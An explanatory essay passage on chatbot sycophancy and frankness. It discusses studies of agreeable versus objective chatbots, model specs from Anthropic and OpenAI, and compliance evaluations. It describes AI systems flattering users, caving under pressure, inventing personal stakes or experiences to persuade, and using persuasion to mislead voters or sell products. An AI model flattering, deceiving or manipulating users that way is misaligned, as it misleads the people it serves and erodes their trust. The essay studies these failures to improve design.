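A gentler manner may weaken the objection itself. Naveed and Fain told their mildly agreeable chatbot to acknowledge users' views before raising concerns. After repeated pressure in a test of common misconceptions, 45% of its answers were correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, and people didn't rate it as more respectful. They also told it to avoid direct criticism, so the acknowledgment may not have caused the lower score.

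*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) analysed 32,340 responses from 14 models to users who challenged them. The models apologised and validated the user as often when they kept their claim as when they revised it. A user may therefore think a polite chatbot has given in when it hasn't, so the chatbot should state plainly whether its answer has changed.

### Pretending to have a stake

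A chatbot could also claim a stake or experience it doesn't have. It could tell the woman that it would be heartbroken to see her lose her savings, or that it once ran a bakery that failed because of the rent. People might well believe such a chatbot more, as they did the ambassadors who had installed their own solar panels. But these claims give her no more reason to accept its objection, because a chatbot that was wrong about the rent could make them just as easily.

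A made-up story that persuades users to accept more objections would increase both the good done by a helpful system and the harm done by a bad one. In the tax example, raising acceptance of all objections from 60% to 90% would raise the net gain from 10.2 to 15.3. But if the system objected to 30 right answers instead of 7, the same story would increase the net loss from 3.6 to 5.4. Users would have no way to tell which system they had, and once they discovered the lie, they would have a reason to doubt everything else it had told them. Anthropic makes a related point when it describes Claude as being in "an unusually repeated game". Because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

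Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out such tactics. Claude should not tell white lies or create false impressions of itself, even with technically true statements, and it may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. A business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude may not claim to be human when somebody sincerely asks. If the woman asks Claude to play a bankrupt baker, Claude isn't deceiving her, because both know it is an act.

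### What developers ask of their models

The January 2026 version of the constitution also says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it counts deliberately vague answers given to placate someone as a breach of honesty. Claude should volunteer information if it reasonably concludes the user would want it, so it should probably mention the rent even if the woman asked only for help with a menu. It should also respect her right to reach her own conclusion. Another reason for restraint, according to Anthropic, is that a model talking to so many people could influence a whole society by nudging each of them towards its own views.

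OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version already included the rule "Don't be sycophantic". In October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version built around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include being honest about what the model is unsure of and strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves.

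Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's most relevant passage. Under it, the model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and may raise those consequences, for example when someone is about to send an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of a user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. A hard case might be how often to repeat an objection after the woman has said she is signing the lease.

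OpenAI has tested whether its models follow these rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts covering every section of the Spec that concerns text. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts are simple and not weighted by importance, and one of OpenAI's own models graded the answers. The overall score also covers much besides disagreement, such as whether a chatbot allowed to write only one haiku refuses to write three. The test dates from March, so it measures compliance with an earlier version of the Spec. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

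Naveed and Fain's results provide an outside check on disagreement in particular. Their chatbots all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated opinions 72 to 80% of the time, depending on the test, where a neutral model would score 50%. It also accepted the user's framing of a situation in half of its answers. The objective version, which was given a few sentences of instruction, did so in only a fifth, so the developer could evidently have made the chatbot franker.

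Anthropic also admits that Claude's behaviour may not match its constitution, and promises to report the differences in its system cards. Outsiders can check those reports, but Anthropic still decides which differences to look for.

### Whether frankness pays

Developers may hesitate to build frank chatbots because users rate them lower. But in an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI.

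In Naveed and Fain's results, the two flattering versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one, so a company may gain nothing by making an already agreeable chatbot more flattering. It would struggle to sell a franker one, especially when users can't see the benefit. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails with a chatbot's feedback. Those with the objective version added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 for those with the mildly agreeable one, but the finished emails were not detectably better.

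An AI system that readily corrects its users may be easier to sell to people who pay for mistakes. An accounting firm that has to correct its clients' tax returns has a reason to choose the system that catches the most errors, even if its staff find it tiresome. Individual users might accept a franker setting if they chose it before they had a plan to defend. A developer that trains only on users' immediate ratings will miss these benefits.

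### Better at correcting, better at misleading

A more serious objection is that anything that helps a chatbot correct people could also help it mislead them. Jülich cites experiments in which short conversations with language models, often containing inaccurate claims, moved voters more than traditional campaign advertising did. A company that had learned how to get people to accept corrections could use the same methods to sell them products.

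The objection applies to some designs more than others. A sympathetic manner or a one-sided explanation can make any claim easier to accept. A warranty costs more the more often the system is wrong, and an independent record exposes a bad system. Sources that users can check fall in between. They help people who read them carefully, but physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues accepted most wrong corrections when a source seemed to support them.

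Developers should measure acceptance of right and wrong corrections separately. They could also test each new feature on a system they had deliberately made unreliable. If adding links to sources raised acceptance of right corrections from 60% to 80% and of wrong ones from 30% to 35%, users would be better at telling the two apart, and the feature would probably be worth having. If acceptance of wrong corrections rose to 60% instead, users of an unreliable system would be much easier to mislead, and developers should change the feature before releasing it.
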